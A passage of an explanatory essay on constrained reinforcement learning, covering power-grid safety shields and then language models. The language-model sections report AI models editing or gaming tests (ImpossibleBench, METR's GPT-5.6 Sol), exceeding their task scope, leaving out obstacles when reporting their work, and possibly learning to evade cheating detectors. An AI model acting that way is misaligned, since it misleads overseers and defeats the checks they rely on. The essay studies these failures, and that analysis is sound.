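The improvement after a line outage is larger. But PPO with the shield still had an average peak loading of 1.14, though Malik describes safety as something the shield enforces however good the policy is. The city example helps explain how this can happen. If the city loses its short line while drawing 120 units, the loading on the long line immediately reaches 1.2. According to the paper's appendix, the agent can only do nothing or disconnect a line, and the shield replaces a blocked action with doing nothing. Doing nothing leaves the long line overloaded, and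 disconnecting it blacks out the city.

To prevent this, the shield would have to act before the storm, while the grid still has safe options. It can't do that if it checks only one step ahead and assumes no outage. Malik acknowledges the one-step limitation and suggests simulating several steps to catch overloads that develop later.

The two-layer controller did much better after outages, but the shield blocked only one of its actions in every four episodes. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the learned policy or its choice of goals. The outage test didn't include the same controller without a shield, which would have helped show how much the shield contributed.

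Malik also ran the controllers on a larger grid without retraining them:

| Controller on the larger grid | Steps survived | Average peak loading |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200 | 0.88 |
| Shield only | 200 | 0.91 |
| Two-layer controller without shield | 200 | 0.98 |
| Two-layer controller with shield | 200 | 0.87 |

In Malik's test, plain PPO survived every episode, and its peak loading was almost the same as the full system's. These results do not support Malik's conclusion that plain reinforcement learning is insufficient for grid control. The test was also too short to separate the controllers, at 200 five-minute steps, or less than 17 hours. In *RL2Grid*, plain PPO lasted about 480 steps on average on the grid with 36 substations, which was a poor result.

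The paper has a single author and contains several inconsistencies. The main text describes a shield that searches for the nearest safe action and typically uses a limit of 1.0, while the appendix describes one that defaults to doing nothing and uses 0.98. The paper describes the larger grid as having 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another. A note about replacing the figures with charts from an earlier draft was also left in the text. The results justify further tests of such shields, but they are weak evidence that this one would keep a real grid safe.

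### Rules and simulation in the competitions

Much of the progress in this field came from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE launched in 2019. Van der Sar and colleagues describe how the winning controllers gradually added fixed rules and simulation around the learned part.

Two teams won the 2019 competition, which involved running a 14-substation grid for a month by switching connections. One team relied purely on learning. The other had its agent step in only when line loadings passed a warning threshold, then simulated the agent's top few suggestions and used the best. According to the survey, every later competition solution it covers used such a threshold.

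The 2020 contests introduced a grid with 36 substations and about 65,000 possible actions, and later added an opponent that disconnected lines. The team that won both parts of the second contest used a neural network to shortlist actions, then chose among them based on their risk of overloading lines. When the grid was safe, a rule restored its original connections.

The 2021 winner added more layers of control. If no single switching action solved a problem, it tried a sequence of them. If that failed, it changed power generation, and as a last resort it considered disconnecting lines. It could also raise an alarm for a human operator.

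In the city example, a simulation would show that splitting the substation lowers the highest loading from 1.2 to 0.8. A controller that picks the action with the lowest predicted maximum loading would therefore split the substation, whereas the reward in *RL2Grid* does not favour doing so. The learned part of the controller mainly saves time by narrowing down which actions to simulate, since simulating tens of thousands every five minutes could take too long.

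Some successful entries used no learning when choosing how to run the grid. In 2021, the second-placed team simulated 208 actions whenever the grid was in danger and took the one with the lowest maximum loading. In 2022, the second- and third-placed teams also relied on search instead of a learned policy. That year's second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but couldn't improve on its search.

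Learning still had some successes. The 2022 competition winner combined a version of the Go program AlphaZero with a separate optimiser that adjusted generation. Outside the competitions, a simple agent trained on a modified 14-substation grid completed 96.5% of its one-week scenarios by splitting substations. It needed very few layouts and switched at only three substations, which suggests that a small grid may not require a sophisticated policy.

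The competitions gave only limited evidence about the N-1 rule. Van der Sar and colleagues say the basic rules anticipate no failures, and that the opponent added later made agents act more securely. The 2023 winner trained its agent partly on examples of actions that would limit the damage from a future line failure. This is closer to how operators plan, but it doesn't prove that the grid could survive every possible failure at every step.

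### From the simulator to the control room

RTE's involvement in the competitions and both benchmarks shows that a major operator is interested in the technology, but the benchmarks describe controllers for research. *RL2Grid* says that human operators currently change a grid's connections manually, based on what they have done before. *MARL2GRID-TR* says that agents trained on its tasks cannot be deployed directly on real grids.

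For future use, the 2026 paper proposes offline simulation, safety filters and a trial in *shadow mode*, where a controller runs alongside the operators without affecting the grid. Operators could then compare its suggestions with their own decisions, including during real outages. They would still have to simulate the effect of following a suggestion, because on the real grid they would see only the results of their own actions.

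The benchmarks also simplify the equipment that a controller would need to work with. Real grids can have hundreds or thousands of buses, and operators can't connect every component to every busbar. *MARL2GRID-TR* notes that its simulator leaves out very fast electrical changes and much of the detail of protection systems, which disconnect equipment automatically. *RL2Grid* adds that operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, whereas the simulator lets a line stay overloaded for two steps without disconnecting it.

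Operators could also use a learned controller as an adviser and approve each action themselves. With a do-nothing rule, it would make suggestions only when a line came close to its limit, so operators would not have to review one every five minutes. The 2021 competition tested a related arrangement in which the agent acted alone but could call for help. The agent earned points for warning of a failure in good time and naming the right area of the grid, and its alarms were limited so that it couldn't call for help all the time. After a warning, an operator still needs enough time to find a safe action, and few may remain by then.

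## Does the same gap appear in language models?

The same gap appears in language models. Models that write software sometimes pass their tests by breaking rules in their instructions. Lagrange multipliers also work on language models, but only with a cost signal. A sensor can measure a robot's speed, but a person or another model has to judge whether a language model stayed within its permitted scope, and can judge wrongly.

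### Rewards from passing tests

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token. In reinforcement learning with automatic scoring, the model attempts a task and a program computes the reward by checking the result. For a mathematics problem, the program can compare the model's answer with the known answer. For software, it can run a set of tests and give a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A coding agent can also edit files and run commands, so it may be able to change the tests.

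This reward leaves out at least two preferences. The agent should not alter the tests, and it should not act outside the scope of its task, for example by using a system without authorisation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug, earning a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. One attempt fixes the bug, one changes the failing test so that it passes, and six fail. The rewards average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), described earlier, gives both passing attempts a score of 1.73 and each failed attempt −0.58, so training encourages changing the test as strongly as fixing the bug. If the bug is too hard to fix and only the attempt that changes the test passes, that attempt scores 2.65. This reward therefore encourages rule-breaking most on the hardest problems.

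Developers can prevent some of this by hiding the tests or restoring the original tests before scoring. The arithmetic shows only what an unprotected reward would encourage, so finding out how often trained models break such rules requires an experiment.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by taking coding problems from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written descriptions. In one problem, a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test expects 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the written description and leave the tests alone, so it can pass only by breaking a rule.

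The tasks come in two versions. A "one-off" task changes the expected answer in a single test, while a "conflicting" task keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. Another language model wrote the changes. For the problems from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in real software projects, Zhong and colleagues removed any task that the original correct solution or an empty one could pass.

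GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which mostly involve writing a single function. More capable models generally broke the rules more often on the SWE-bench tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 broke them less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Zhong and colleagues obtained these figures with instructions they had refined to discourage cheating. The strictest version told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. With this version, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks and o3, another OpenAI model, on 33%. With two looser versions, both models cheated on more than 85%. Only one of the looser versions also told the model to pass all the tests, so a model that cheated under that version was following one instruction while breaking another.

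The different instructions made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, solvable problems. A developer who looked only at those scores could not tell which instructions led to so much rule-breaking.

Letting the models stop and ask for human help also reduced cheating. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting problems from 33% to 38%, and the average pass rate on the ordinary ones from 80% to 83%.

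The rates apply to tasks with no honest way to pass, so they probably overstate how often the same models cheat in ordinary work. *ImpossibleBench* also tested finished models. Test-based rewards in training plausibly taught them to cheat, but the experiment did not test this. Marzari and colleagues, by contrast, trained their running robots themselves and could compare the results of different training methods.

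### The same runs scored three ways

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered the problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

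METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
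|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

An example helps explain the spread. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solving 8 honestly, cheating on 6 and failing 6. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 57% if they are left out and 70% if they count as successes. The 40% rate puts the time horizon below the length of these tasks, and the other two put it above.

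METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure does not give a clean measure of ability either, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. METR relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.)

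A score can therefore be high because a model is capable, because it breaks rules, or for both reasons. Much of the speeding robots' extra return likewise came from breaking the limit. In both cases, someone has to count the breaches separately from the score. A program could count the robots' breaches from their recorded speeds, but METR had to detect cheating in the model's attempts and decide what counted as cheating.

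### Staying within scope

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and having it keep working when a task gets difficult, in an interview published in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at persisting through difficult tasks. This trade-off resembles the conflict between running fast and obeying a speed limit, although one model's results can't show that greater persistence caused the problem with scope.

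The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a related test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often models went beyond their intended scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, and a result of zero does not rule out rare breaches. The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that developers need to repeat such tests for every new version.

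OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

### Learning the cost from people

When no sensor can measure a breach, developers can train a model to estimate the cost. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this for harmful text in *Safe RLHF*. They asked people to compare answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They used the helpfulness comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, and the harmlessness comparisons to train a separate *cost model*.

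People also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. These labels fix the zero point of the cost scale, so that a positive cost means unsafe and a negative cost means safe. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the cost model's estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe is

$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C(x,y)}}$$

A cost of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a cost of 2 to 88% and a cost of −2 to 12%.

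Dai and colleagues first wrote the preference as a requirement that every answer have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost and trained the model with a Lagrange multiplier, as with the robots.

With this average, the model can make up for a very harmful answer by making harmless answers even more clearly harmless. If nine answers have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, which meets a limit of zero. A cost of 0 or 1 doesn't allow this offsetting, so a robot can't make up for speeding by running especially slowly.

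Dai and colleagues first tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained in three rounds. People judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. People and GPT-4 also rated the final model as more helpful than the original, so it had not become safer simply by refusing to answer.

This result can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because from the second round researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. This matches the results with fixed penalties in robots and games.

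Later methods use the cost differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer. It also describes several other methods. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its average, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

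The stricter limits address the offsetting problem, but a guarantee about a learned cost is only as reliable as the cost model. *Safe RLHF* covers harmful answers to single questions, so it doesn't show that a multiplier can keep a coding agent within scope over a long task. That would require a cost model that can follow everything the agent does.

### When the cost signal is wrong

Some rules for language models are easy to check. A program can compare the test files before and after an attempt to detect edits, or make the files read-only, which acts as a simple shield. In *ImpossibleBench*, read-only tests prevented edits while preserving performance on ordinary problems. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Other models often wrote code that treated the tested cases specially, which read-only files can't prevent. Hiding the tests reduced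 successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered performance on ordinary problems.

"Do not edit these files" is therefore exact but covers only part of what the designer wants. "Solve the problem honestly" and "stay within scope" cover more, but someone has to interpret them, and people disagree about such judgements. In *Safe RLHF*, the people labelling the answers agreed with each other about safety 66.53% of the time. The cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe with 95.62% accuracy in the first round, but only 84.54% and 85.88% in the next two, and misjudging about one answer in seven makes it a poor basis for enforcing a safety limit.

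Longer tasks are harder to judge. Zhong and colleagues asked language models to detect cheating in records of attempts at their impossible tasks. The models detected 86% to 89% of it on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If a judge catches half of all breaches and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%. A designer could allow for this by halving the threshold, as long as the judge kept catching half of the breaches.

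But training can change which breaches occur. Suppose breaking a rule gains a reward of 1 and each detected breach has a penalty of 2. If the judge detects 90% of obvious breaches, their average reward is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and training discourages them. If it detects only 10% of subtle breaches, their average reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and training encourages them. If a model that broke the rule in 20% of its attempts switched from obvious to subtle breaches, the measured rate would fall from 18% to 2%, although the model would break the rule just as often. If the threshold were 2%, the multiplier would stop rising.

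This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, but METR has a similar concern about future models. It found the overt misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could push the model to conceal its intentions.
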